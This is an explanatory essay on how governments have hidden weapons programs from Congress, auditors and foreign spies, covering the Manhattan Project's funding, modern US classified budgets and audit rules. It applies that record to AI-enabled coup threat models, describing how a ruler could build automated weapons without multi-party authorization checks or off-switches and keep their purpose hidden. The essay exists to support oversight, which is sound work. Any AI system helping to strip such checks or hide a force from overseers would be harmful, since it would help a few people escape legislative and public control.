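# Hiding weapons programs from legislatures, auditors and foreign intelligence: the historical record, and whether an unchecked automated force could be built unseen

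## What is a parallel weapons program, and from whom is it hidden?

A parallel weapons program is one that a government runs alongside its acknowledged program and hides from some or all of the bodies entitled to oversee it. In the Manhattan Project, for example, the United States built the first atomic bombs without the knowledge of most members of Congress. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and admitted to it only after dismantling it. Iraq pursued a bomb while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. We now know from documents and witnesses how officials in these countries hid money, sites and people, and how outsiders eventually learned of the programs.

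That record also bears on a mostly future problem. Suppose a country builds automated weapons that work only if several institutions approve their use. The ruler still controls the factories and the software, so he can build the next batch without that requirement. The requirement therefore protects the country only if somebody notices the change in time to stop him.

### The check that a builder can leave out

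An authorization check is a requirement, built into a weapon or its command system, that several people or institutions approve any use of force. The case for having one is that machines could replace soldiers, who can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that even dictators depend on people who can refuse. Robots that fully replace soldiers would do so only if someone designed them to. The report considers AI systems well beyond those of 2025, better than top human experts at work such as weapons design. With less advanced automation, more people would still be able to refuse.

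Forethought outlines two ways to restore the possibility of refusal. A military could keep its ordinary chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or the machines could act in large groups, but only on orders that several people had approved. Larger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The report also proposes a hard-coded remote off-switch, so that shutdown does not depend on a neural network behaving as its trainers hoped.

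*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) similarly treats human authority as a property of a system's design. Staff must be able to reject the software's output, trace which model and data produced it, and refer hard cases to their superiors, and the software must be unable to trigger force by itself. This is surely better than trusting an operator to be careful under pressure, but whoever holds the design can change it. An approval requirement consists of some code, some credentials and perhaps a few components, and unlike the enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb, it isn't needed for the weapon to work. A drone's airframe, motor, sensors and gun work just as well without it, and the drone responds faster.

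Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, described the builder's advantage on the AI-risk podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). The government owns the machines and decides which software they run, and nobody else can load a rival system onto them. He also described a more extreme case, in which a leader sets up automated factories inside a military research project and uses weapons that were never part of the official forces. He conceded that this case depends heavily on what extremely capable AI could invent with modest physical facilities.

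In either case, the program would produce an unchecked automated force, meaning armed machines that obey one leader or small group and can act without anyone else's authorization.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but offers some reasons for hope. Other powerful people would lose from the removal of shared control and could resist it. Many potential usurpers are also opportunists, who would seize power if they had the means but would not work for years to create them. This second reason also applies to a parallel force, since building one takes sustained and deliberate effort. The first reason applies poorly, because generals, judges and legislators would keep their vetoes over the existing force and have nothing to resist until they learned about the new one.

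Those a parallel program is hidden from might learn of it quite early. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) responded to the fear that states would secretly prepare fully autonomous modes for weapons they had declared to be under human control. It argued that any militarily potent system would need extensive development and testing in that mode, on a scale hard to conceal, especially once a treaty and accepted norms forbade it. This argument is persuasive for a new kind of weapon, but weaker for a copy of one the state has already tested openly, with only the requirement for human approval removed. ICRAC also relied partly on a treaty that does not exist.

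Secrecy is also only one route to such a force. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that a president could build one openly, arguing that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson could not rule out that American law as written would allow it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes American policy as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A single commander loyal to the ruler could satisfy that wording. A ruler needs a parallel program only if he expects to lose the public argument or does not want to risk having it.

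### Existence, purpose and progress

A government can hide a weapons program's existence, its purpose, or its progress. Most of Congress did not know the Manhattan Project existed. South Africa announced in 1970 that it had a way to enrich uranium, but hid the purpose of the work by presenting it as peaceful. American intelligence analysts knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb but misjudged its progress, and expected the first test to come later than August 1949, when it took place.

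A program's existence, purpose and progress differ considerably in how hard they are to hide. To hide its existence, officials must conceal every building, payment and absent scientist or explain them in some other way. To hide its purpose, they need only a believable civilian or defensive reason for what anyone can see. Progress is often the easiest to hide, because outsiders who know about a plant and its purpose may still be unable to count what it produces.

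For an unchecked automated force, the purpose is probably the most important thing to hide. The secret would be whose orders a particular batch of drones would follow, since a country with a large drone industry cannot hide that it makes drones and has little reason to try.

### Three watchers

The bodies that might notice fall into three groups, and each works from different evidence.

A legislature sees requests for money and hears testimony. It can refuse funds, summon officials and demand documents, so on paper it is the most powerful watcher. But the executive drafts the requests and supplies most of the witnesses. A member who reads a budget line for "research facilities" learns only what a ministry chose to call the spending. A government may also brief a handful of senior members and leave hundreds of others to vote without knowing what they are voting for.

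Auditors see accounts and vouchers, the documents that record and justify individual payments. They are good at finding money that went somewhere other than the stated place, and payments with no documents behind them. When officials withhold documents, auditors can issue a qualified audit opinion, a statement that they could not fully confirm the accounts, with the reason. Readers then know that there is a gap and roughly how large it is, but not what the money was spent on. Even accounts in perfect order can conceal a weapons program, because an honest invoice for ten thousand electric motors does not show what the motors will drive.

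A foreign intelligence service can photograph construction from orbit, track orders placed with foreign suppliers, intercept messages, and recruit or debrief people who worked inside the program. It needs nobody's permission, which is its main advantage over the inspectors whom states admit under treaties. A 2009 article on verification in The Foreign Service Journal, the magazine of the American diplomats' association, lists satellite and other technical collection, data exchanges and on-site inspections among the available methods. It notes that the inspected state must agree to the terms of an inspection and that a visit shows only one place at one time. A foreign service usually lacks access to internal records such as payment vouchers, minutes of meetings and the wording of orders.

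A program can be visible to one watcher and hidden from another because each sees different evidence. For example, a government might build a weapons plant in a remote valley and call it a fertilizer works. Foreign analysts might notice a double fence and a power line far too large for fertilizer production, while at home the legislature approves an agricultural subsidy and the auditor matches every invoice to a delivery. The analysts would then know more about the country's weapons than its own legislators do, but they may well say nothing, since a warning would expose their sources and might look like a rival's propaganda.

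A program can also be easier for a country's own legislature to discover than for foreign intelligence. If a defense ministry rewrites the software that determines who may command its existing drones, satellites will have nothing new to photograph, but a legislative committee could learn of the change by asking one well-placed engineer.

### How workers and suppliers can take part without knowing

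Watchers depend on people who know something, and two features of weapons work reduce the number of such people.

Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information needed for his or her own task. A machinist receives a drawing of a part but not of the machine it fits, and the accountant who pays for the metal knows only the supplier and the price. Thousands of people can then work on a weapon that only a few dozen fully understand. Forethought holds that building a significant military force has until now needed many people over long periods, "making secrecy virtually impossible". That is too strong as a general claim about weapons, because far more people can work on a weapon than understand it, as the Manhattan Project showed. The claim holds better for a program's existence than for its purpose, since the machinist's neighbors know that there is a factory. Automation matters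 to the argument because it would leave fewer workers who could reveal anything. Compartmentalization also has drawbacks for the builder, since people who cannot see each other's work cannot correct it, and the unusual rules may themselves attract attention.

Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, can similarly hide a weapons program from people outside it, because buying them does not by itself reveal a weapon. A vacuum pump may serve a food-packing line or a uranium enrichment plant. Small motors, batteries, cameras and computer chips go into both delivery drones and armed ones. The supplier can fill the order in good faith, and a customs officer who inspects the crate will find what the label describes. Whole factories can also be dual-use. In its proposed rules for military AI, Forethought therefore argues that overseers should look at what machinery could produce,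 whatever its owners intend. It gives the example of an autonomous factory for general-purpose drones and robots that its owner could quickly and discreetly convert to weapons production.

The rule makes sense because a faster conversion leaves less time for anyone to observe it. But a rule about what a factory could make also covers a great deal of ordinary industry, and watchers who treat every such factory as suspect will produce false positives, concluding that a hidden program exists when it does not.

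### What counts as detecting a program

A legislature, auditor or foreign intelligence service has detected a weapons program when it has learned that the program exists, understood its purpose, done both while the program can still be stopped, and convinced someone able to act. If it fails at any of these, the builder can still finish the program.

Analysts know the valley plant exists from the day the first satellite image arrives, but they may not learn its purpose for years. The purpose of an unchecked automated force could stay hidden even longer, because the force is distinguished by something missing from its software.

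Arms control has a standard test for whether a violation is detected in time. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the 1980s treaty on intermediate-range missiles, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit. This definition tolerates small violations, but how small depends on what the weapons are for. A force meant for use at home can be small and still decisive. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson explains on AXRP that soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, so a tenth of the military might be enough if it could make victory look settled.

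The time it takes to respond after discovery also matters. Suppose a force takes 24 months to build and a watcher learns of it in month 15, nine months before it is complete. If it takes five months to convince the people who can intervene and they need another six months to act, they finish in month 26, two months too late.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. The consequences Iklé examined were world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the balance the agreement had disturbed, and measures that go beyond restoring it. A year later he published an article titled "After Detection—What?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*,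 called this the fundamental question of arms control compliance. A working paper from Deep Cuts, a commission of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, describes effective response as probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Foreign Service Journal makes timely remedies a condition for calling an agreement verifiable.

All of these writers were thinking of one state watching another, with its own army to back up a complaint. A legislature that discovers its ruler's private force has no army with which to restore the balance, so it cannot use half of Iklé's list and must persuade others while they are still free to act. An auditor is weaker still. Even an auditor who traces every payment and works out a year early what the machines are for has failed if only the minister who ordered them is entitled to read the report.

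## How did the Manhattan Project spend $2 billion when so few in Congress knew?

By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had cost $2,191,000,000, according to General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed it. Congress had voted all of this money, but *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) names only seven members, out of 531, who knew what it was for. Officials first used funds that Congress had approved for other purposes. When those ran short, they asked for more under vague headings, and the leaders of both parties made sure that nobody questioned the requests.

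### Spending money already voted

The early sums were tiny. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010), President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that a bomb might be possible. The committee worked inside the Bureau of Standards, a small federal physics laboratory that could absorb its costs. The Army and Navy made the first transfer of funds in February 1940, $6,000 for materials, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account of the project.

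On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, to find out what a bomb would cost, and indicated that he would find the money. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) describes this as one of several decisions he made in secret. On December 16, nine days after Pearl Harbor, Bush told a small group of senior officials that pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. The Smyth Report lists a Budget Bureau official, H. L. Smith, among those present, so the President's budget staff knew of the work more than two years before congressional leaders did. Two days later the project's scientific committee gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on separating uranium, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office.

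Bush wanted the Army to take over once large-scale construction began. *The Manhattan Project* attributes the choice of the Army's Corps of Engineers to the need for security and the Corps's building experience. The Corps also had a great deal of construction money. A report from about the end of 1942, which the National Security Archive has published, put the cost of the whole program at around $400 million and noted that $85 million had already come from construction funds under the Chief of Engineers. Groves later explained that plans were changing too fast for a regular budget, so the War Department allotted him money as he needed it.

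That left $315 million to find. Bush advised Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend a request before an appropriations committee. He suggested that the President instead ask Congress in the spring for money to spend at his own discretion. According to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush gave this advice because he expected Congress to leak and doubted that any committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably right about the committees' disbelief.

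If so, secrecy protected the project from rejection as well as from Germany. An appropriations committee is supposed to turn down expensive schemes that it finds implausible, but here it had no chance to do so. It also couldn't notice that the final cost was about five times Bush's estimate, or question the intelligence that justified the hurry. The 1942 report warned that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but Gosling concludes that the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning.

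### The leaders agree to hide the requests

By 1944 the War Department could no longer pay for the project out of existing funds. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times congressional reporter who reconstructed the episode, says in the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that officials worried Germany was moving faster and decided to ask Congress for $800 million in new money that year.

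Around February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and Bush met three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. Stimson went through spending to date, expected costs and the construction schedule. Marshall explained how the bomb fit into the war plans, and Bush described the science and what the weapon could do. According to Groves, the three leaders approved without reservation and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

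Stimson and Bush also briefed four senators: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee. Edmondson found that one of them learned of the meeting by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his own staff where he was going. Thomas wrote later that he had never heard of fission. (Statecraft puts the number of legislators who knew at eight, and Edmondson says seven or eight.)

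Under the House arrangement Groves described, the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it had placed the project's money. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin, and the three would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had looked into these items with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question the spending. Everyone else would hear only the most general reasons.

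Most of the project's money before July 1945 came under two headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". The second could cover almost anything that helped a factory make munitions sooner. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about that heading, although members had argued in committee about details such as the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force. She admitted that she would have overlooked the phrase too.

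The choice of whom to tell probably mattered more than the wording. Martin, White and Bridges were Republicans, so a suspicious Republican who went to his leaders would have found that they already knew and approved. Even so, one of the seven apparently told a reporter about the money. Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught the man looking guilty beside the reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the story never ran.

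### Truman and Engel go looking for waste

The Army could not hide the construction. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee it took over thousands of acres of farmland, paid more than 1,000 residents $34 an acre and gave them three weeks to leave. Stimson's *Statement on the Atomic Bomb*, issued on August 6, 1945, put the new town's population at about 78,000 and the Hanford site in Washington State at 430,000 acres. People who had lost their farms, or who were building houses for thousands of newcomers, could write to their congressmen.

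Land purchases first drew the attention of Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee investigating the defense program. In June 1943 its staff began asking about land bought near Pasco, Washington, for what would become the Hanford plutonium works. According to OSTI, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to drop the site from his investigations, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Truman took Stimson's word without evidence about the project itself. When the committee decided at one point to visit Pasco, the War Department refused to allow it.

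How much Truman learned is unclear. OSTI says he did not realize at the time that he had come across the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein, citing David McCullough's biography, says Truman partly understood its goal and let it slip to a constituent. Both could be true if he had heard roughly what the plant was for but knew nothing of the larger program. He stopped asking, and even as Vice President in 1945 he received no briefing. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the small group that set atomic policy, so access depended on Roosevelt's trust rather than on the office a person held.

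Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He toured Army sites at his own expense looking for waste. According to Thomas's memoir, as Edmondson reports it, Engel became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Early in 1944 he demanded to visit the project, but Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson persuaded him to wait.

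A year later members of Congress were losing patience, as Patterson warned Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated February 25. About two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more War Department money into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the secret project had already cost $1.2 billion, three times the 1942 estimate, and declined to answer several questions. They raised no objection. But Engel was furious that the War Department had refused to give him details, and had written to Stimson to complain.

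On February 24 Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he himself did not know what the project was, but that Bush and other very eminent people backed it and some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. He also reproached Engel for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. Engel answered that his committee had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

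Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the War Department, suggested that Patterson show Engel roughly how much the project had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. He had to decide by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. Patterson recommended handing over the figures, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while. He also proposed that congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives, all discreet, to tour the two main sites.

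Groves gave his version twenty years later in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. He remembered spending most of an afternoon with Stimson on a letter to stop Engel from making a speech about waste at Oak Ridge, and said the letter worked perfectly. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few colleagues, on a trip that Roosevelt approved and Truman approved again after Roosevelt's death. Groves claimed that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought and advises some caution about Groves's stories.

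Truman and Engel both had the power to cause the War Department real trouble, but both were asking about waste, and the department could answer those questions without revealing the purpose of the work. Engel could learn exactly what the roads at Oak Ridge had cost without learning what the plant made. A table of costs would not have satisfied him if he had asked why the country needed the plant.

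Most of the project's workers could not have revealed its purpose, because they knew only that something large and secret was going on. Patterson wrote that the project employed 120,000 people, and the number at its peak was about 130,000. He blamed them for much of the talk in Congress, because recruiting so many had been difficult, the work had an air of mystery, and members kept hearing from constituents about extravagance and expensive housing. The National Constitution Center says that only a handful of people in the government knew about the whole project. More scientists understood its purpose, but even if a thousand people did, that would be less than 1 percent of the workforce.

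### What Congress learned afterwards

Truman, who had investigated military waste, had agreed to postpone his inquiry into the project until the war was over, but he became President before it ended. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, when the weapon was almost ready and the war was still being fought. It lasted no more than 45 minutes. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein quotes Groves's relieved observation that Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent".

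Officials had known for some time that they would have to tell Congress more. In October 1944 Bush and his deputy, James Conant, persuaded Stimson to set up a committee to recommend postwar legislation. Congress received the Smyth Report on August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and within two years had created new institutions to govern atomic energy and the armed forces. The source for the cost is Groves's total of what he had received and spent. Neither his total nor the Smyth Report checked payments against what the Army got for them, as an audit would have. Eighty years later, according to Statecraft, about a third of the official history prepared under Groves was still classified.

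Congress therefore recovered its authority over the next weapons, but it had no say over the first ones. The test set out earlier was whether a watcher understood a program while it could still be stopped, and everyone in Congress outside the small group of leaders failed it. Truman and Engel had discovered that the project existed, and Patterson's subcommittee knew roughly what it cost, but none of them had officially learned its purpose.

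### What Moscow knew

The Manhattan Project's security kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union. Groves had divided the project into groups that knew little of one another's work, and the Army had a security section for it from the summer of 1942, with help from military intelligence, according to a counterintelligence history that the Federation of American Scientists has published. But some of the scientists designing the bomb were Soviet agents. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to America with the British team, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from August 1944 and gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, passed on information separately. Compartmentalization could do little to stop them, because the people designing a weapon have to understand it.

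On July 24, 1945, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new and unusually destructive bomb. According to recollections in the State Department's *Editor’s Note*, Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it. His calm proves little by itself, but espionage explains it. Stalin had learned about the bomb from his spies before Truman, then Vice President, knew of it.

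The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred without help from spies that secret work was under way. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, and he expected other physicists to respond. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through the foreign journals in a university library and found almost nothing about fission. The well-known American specialists seemed to have stopped publishing on it. He concluded that their work had become secret because it now had a military use, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb program.

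Flyorov was right. Leo Szilard and other physicists in America had begun withholding results in 1939 for fear of helping Germany. But his inference depended on unusual conditions. Physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission until shortly before, so a sudden silence stood out, and he knew the field well enough to notice who was missing. The silence could also have had an innocent explanation, such as physicists leaving the subject for radar or other war work, in which case he would have been wrong. Nor could he learn from it where the Americans were working or how far they had got.

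Soviet agents in Britain had warned Moscow about bomb research there in 1941, before Flyorov's letter. Moscow could infer from the journals that something was secret, while its spies could report what it was and how it worked. Moscow kept this intelligence to itself, so it did not help Congress. Pry notes that the Smyth Report, which informed Congress, also helped the Soviet program separate uranium. Officials therefore had some grounds to fear that telling legislators would mean telling foreign rivals.

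### How much would carry over to peacetime?

The project was easier to hide partly because the war budget was so large, an advantage few governments have in peacetime. The United States spent roughly $300 billion on the Second World War, and the bomb took less than 1 percent of that. Nobody could have hidden a $2 billion program in the 1940 defense budget, which totaled only about $1.7 billion. A government with a large military budget today could hide the same share more easily than one with a small budget.

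Congress also deferred to its leaders. Pry argues that Pearl Harbor and the threat from Germany and Japan produced exceptional unity, and that modern American partisanship might make such a project impossible even against an equally grave threat. Bush believed that Congress had paid for the bomb because members trusted their leaders, and the leaders trusted Stimson. Senator Truman's decision to drop his inquiry on Stimson's word is consistent with that.

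People in Congress told Edmondson that the secret could not survive today because some member would reveal it for the attention. She is less sure, because senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to be discreet, leaders would tell very few people, and a reporter with a single source might still hesitate. But she points out that the wartime government censored the press far more heavily than Americans would now imagine. Without that censorship, Rayburn's appeal to one reporter's patriotism would have been a much weaker safeguard.

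Even under these conditions, Patterson was already struggling to contain Engel in early 1945, less than three years after the Army took charge. If the bomb had taken another two or three years, the War Department would have had to explain a bill of several billion dollars to a peacetime Congress. The case is good evidence that a government can hide the purpose of a huge program for a few years, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for a decade.

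A ruler building an unchecked automated force would struggle most to get the agreement that the Manhattan Project had from leaders of both parties. Rayburn and Martin kept the secret because they thought the bomb would be used against a common enemy. A ruler who wants a force that nobody else can veto may well intend to use it against the opposition, so he can hardly ask the opposition's leaders to hide the money. He would have to rely on loyalists, and his opponents would be free to ask questions. They would get further by asking who could command the machines than by asking about waste, since he could answer questions about waste as easily as Patterson did.

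The vague budget heading, however, survived into peacetime. The journalist Tim Weiner, whose book *Blank Check* Edmondson cites, regards the "Expediting Production" money of 1944 as the first American black budget, meaning public money spent on programs whose purpose, amount or existence is classified. That money paid for a single wartime weapon, but American governments hid many other activities in the same way during the Cold War.

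## How can a legislature vote for money whose use it cannot see?

Congress approves secret spending by voting on dollar amounts, while only the few members with access to classified papers see the explanations. In 1944 this depended on a private understanding between the War Department and a handful of congressional leaders. Congress has since added reporting laws and annual audits. From these it can learn a good deal about what secret weapons cost, but it is less likely to learn what they are for or who could order them to fire.

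### Reading a budget with the names removed

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes a list of its research programs every year. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) covers the budget request for fiscal 2027. Most of its lines, such as "Mine Development", give at least a rough idea of what the money would buy. But the Navy wants $1.3 billion for PILOT FISH, $996 million for CHALK CORAL and about $2.3 billion for six other programs with equally uninformative names. Other lines are labeled only "Classified Programs".

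Congress records its decisions on these programs in a classified annex to the public documents that accompany a spending bill. In the joint statement on the fiscal 2026 bill, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, a single sentence refers readers to the annex for all changes to classified programs.

Six committees share responsibility for this money: the armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees of each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) raises the question of whether members and their staff have enough time and access to review it. Some do spend time on it. The House defense appropriators held seven classified sessions while preparing their fiscal 2026 bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, but most House members vote without having attended any of them.

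The published budget can also mislead readers about who will spend the money. The Air Force requests billions of dollars each year that go straight to intelligence agencies, an arrangement known as pass-through funding. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the amount for 2027 at $52.3 billion, or 13.4 percent of the request for the Air Force and Space Force together. In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed moving this money out of the Air Force's accounts, but Congress left the provision out of the final law.

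### Estimating the hidden part by subtraction

Outside analysts can still estimate a good deal of classified spending from public documents. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison 2009) describes a two-step method. The analyst first subtracts the sum of all published line amounts in a category from the category's published total. The remainder is money that the department included in the total but not in any line. The analyst then adds to this remainder the amounts for lines whose code names or vague titles hide their purpose.

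The Army's fiscal 2027 request for applied research shows how the first step works:

| Army applied research, fiscal 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Published total | $914,034,000 |
| Sum of the 18 lines with descriptive titles | $881,151,000 |
| Remainder | $32,883,000 |

We can check this answer because the Army also prints a "Classified Programs" line of exactly $32,883,000. Harrison needed subtraction for the years before fiscal 2008, when the budget documents did not always show such lines.

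Adding code-named programs to the total can matter more than counting the money labeled classified. The Navy labels $2.8 billion of its 2027 research request as classified, and adding the eight code-named programs brings the figure to about $7.4 billion.

Neither step finds secret money budgeted under a dull but believable heading. An analyst using this method would have counted the atomic bomb money listed under "Expediting Production" as ordinary spending. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the fiscal 2025 request included $89.9 billion for programs labelled as classified, 10.6 percent of the department's discretionary total, but warned that there may be more under other labels.

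### The 2026 and 2027 figures

The government also publishes two intelligence totals. The National Intelligence Program covers the CIA and other national agencies, and the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. In *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives a single number for the national program. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* does the same for the military program. The Yeshiva World's *$50 BILLION SECRET*, a reprinted news report, gives the previous year's military request.

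| Spending | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labelled classified, whole department | $37.2 billion | $58.7 billion | Department of War |
| Air Force and Space Force classified programs | $54.6 billion | $74.3 billion | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Air Force pass-through | $48.3 billion | $52.3 billion | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| National Intelligence Program (requests) | $81.9 billion | $81.9 billion | ODNI |
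| Military Intelligence Program (requests) | $33.6 billion | $50.0 billion | The Yeshiva World, Department of War |

These categories overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice.

The military intelligence request rose by 49 percent in one year, and the department declined to publish anything beyond the total. Classified research rose by 58 percent, but its share of all military research fell from 17.7 to 17.1 percent because the total research budget grew faster, from $210 billion to $344 billion. A legislator watching for growth in that share would have seen nothing unusual. A large war budget helped hide the Manhattan Project in much the same way.

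### Telling a dozen members

The most closely held military work takes place in special access programs, which have tighter access rules than their classification level alone would require. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report on them by March 1 each year. The report must give the total budget request for these programs and, for each one, a brief description, the major milestones and the costs. It goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and to the defense subcommittees. The Secretary may not start a new program until 30 days after notifying these committees.

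The Secretary can, however, waive the requirement for a program if he decides that including some information in the report would harm national security. Officials call these programs "waived". Under U.S. Code section 119(e), he must then give the information and his reasons to the chairman and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each defense committee. The committees and subcommittees have twelve such posts, so at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress learn what the Secretary left out.

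This is better than the wartime arrangement in one important respect, because Stimson chose whom to brief, whereas the law now specifies which officeholders must be told. Half of them belong to the minority party. A president who wanted a force to use against his opponents would have to tell some of those opponents about it or break the law.

But the Secretary only has to notify these members, not get their consent. A ranking member who objects can try to remove the money, but must persuade colleagues to cut a program without telling them what it is. The notice must also include only a description, schedule and price, so a truthful notice about a batch of armed drones could omit whose approval the drones need before they shoot.

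The Pentagon restricts some programs under other labels, such as "alternative compensatory control measures", so relabelling a program might have been a way around section 119. Congress has partly closed this route by requiring the department to report on those programs too, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, a summary of the neighboring section. Neither the Secretary nor the Director of National Intelligence may cut off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs. But all these rules depend on officials reporting honestly. If officials never reported a program, the committees would have to learn of it from someone else.

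### A duty to publish that no taxpayer can enforce

The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money". In the late 1960s, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, a taxpayer named William Richardson sued for an account of the money that went to the CIA. A court dismissed that suit, but a second one, challenging the CIA Act of 1949, reached the Supreme Court. The Act lets the agency account for spending "solely on the certificate of the Director", so the director's signature can take the place of the invoices and receipts that an auditor would normally examine.

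In *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Richardson lacked standing, the right to bring a case, and did not decide whether the CIA Act was constitutional. A plaintiff must show an injury of his own, but Richardson's complaint was, in the words quoted in Open Casebook's *United States v. Richardson*, a "general grievance" that he shared with everyone else.

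This reasoning makes the clause nearly impossible for citizens to enforce, because secret accounts keep everybody equally uninformed. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and thought this left the matter to Congress and the voters. But the voters would have to judge secret spending without the accounts Richardson had asked for.

### What auditors can confirm

Secrecy does not by itself prevent a good audit, because auditors with the right clearances can examine classified accounts. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, received a clean opinion in 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year*. A clean opinion means that the auditors found the accounts reliable.

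The public may see an altered version of those accounts under Standard 56, issued in 2018 by the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets the rules for federal accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be "Modified" to Shield Classified Programs* traces the standard to worries at the Defense Department and elsewhere that rigorous audits could expose secrets.

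Suppose an agency owns $40 million of secret drones. Under FASAB's *SFFAS 56* (2020), it may change how it presents them in its public statements, as long as its overall results and net position stay the same. The government may also move a whole component from one agency's accounts to another's. If that component holds the drones, the first agency appears to have $40 million less and the second $40 million more, although the drones haven't moved. FASAB can also issue interpretations that permit further changes, including changes to overall results and net position. An outsider therefore can't reliably tell whether a program is hidden by checking published accounts for discrepancies.

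The standard matters more because the Pentagon has failed every full audit since the first in 2018. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reports that 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed for fiscal 2026, up from 11. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, counts 12, with four more expected by February 2027. The department hopes to pass as a whole in fiscal 2028.

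Failing the audit means that the auditors issued a disclaimer because they lacked enough reliable data to form an opinion. This is worse than a qualified opinion, which identifies the gap. A disclaimer isn't evidence of theft or a secret program. Old software and poor records explain much of the problem, and the department still uses about 149 financial management systems.

Poor records make hidden spending harder to notice. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that in the fiscal 2025 audit, the department could not provide reliable data to verify the existence, completeness or value of the shared spare parts for its F-35 fighter. If auditors cannot confirm the spare parts for one of the world's best-known weapons, they would be unlikely to notice a few hundred million dollars missing elsewhere.

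### The satellite agency's spare billions

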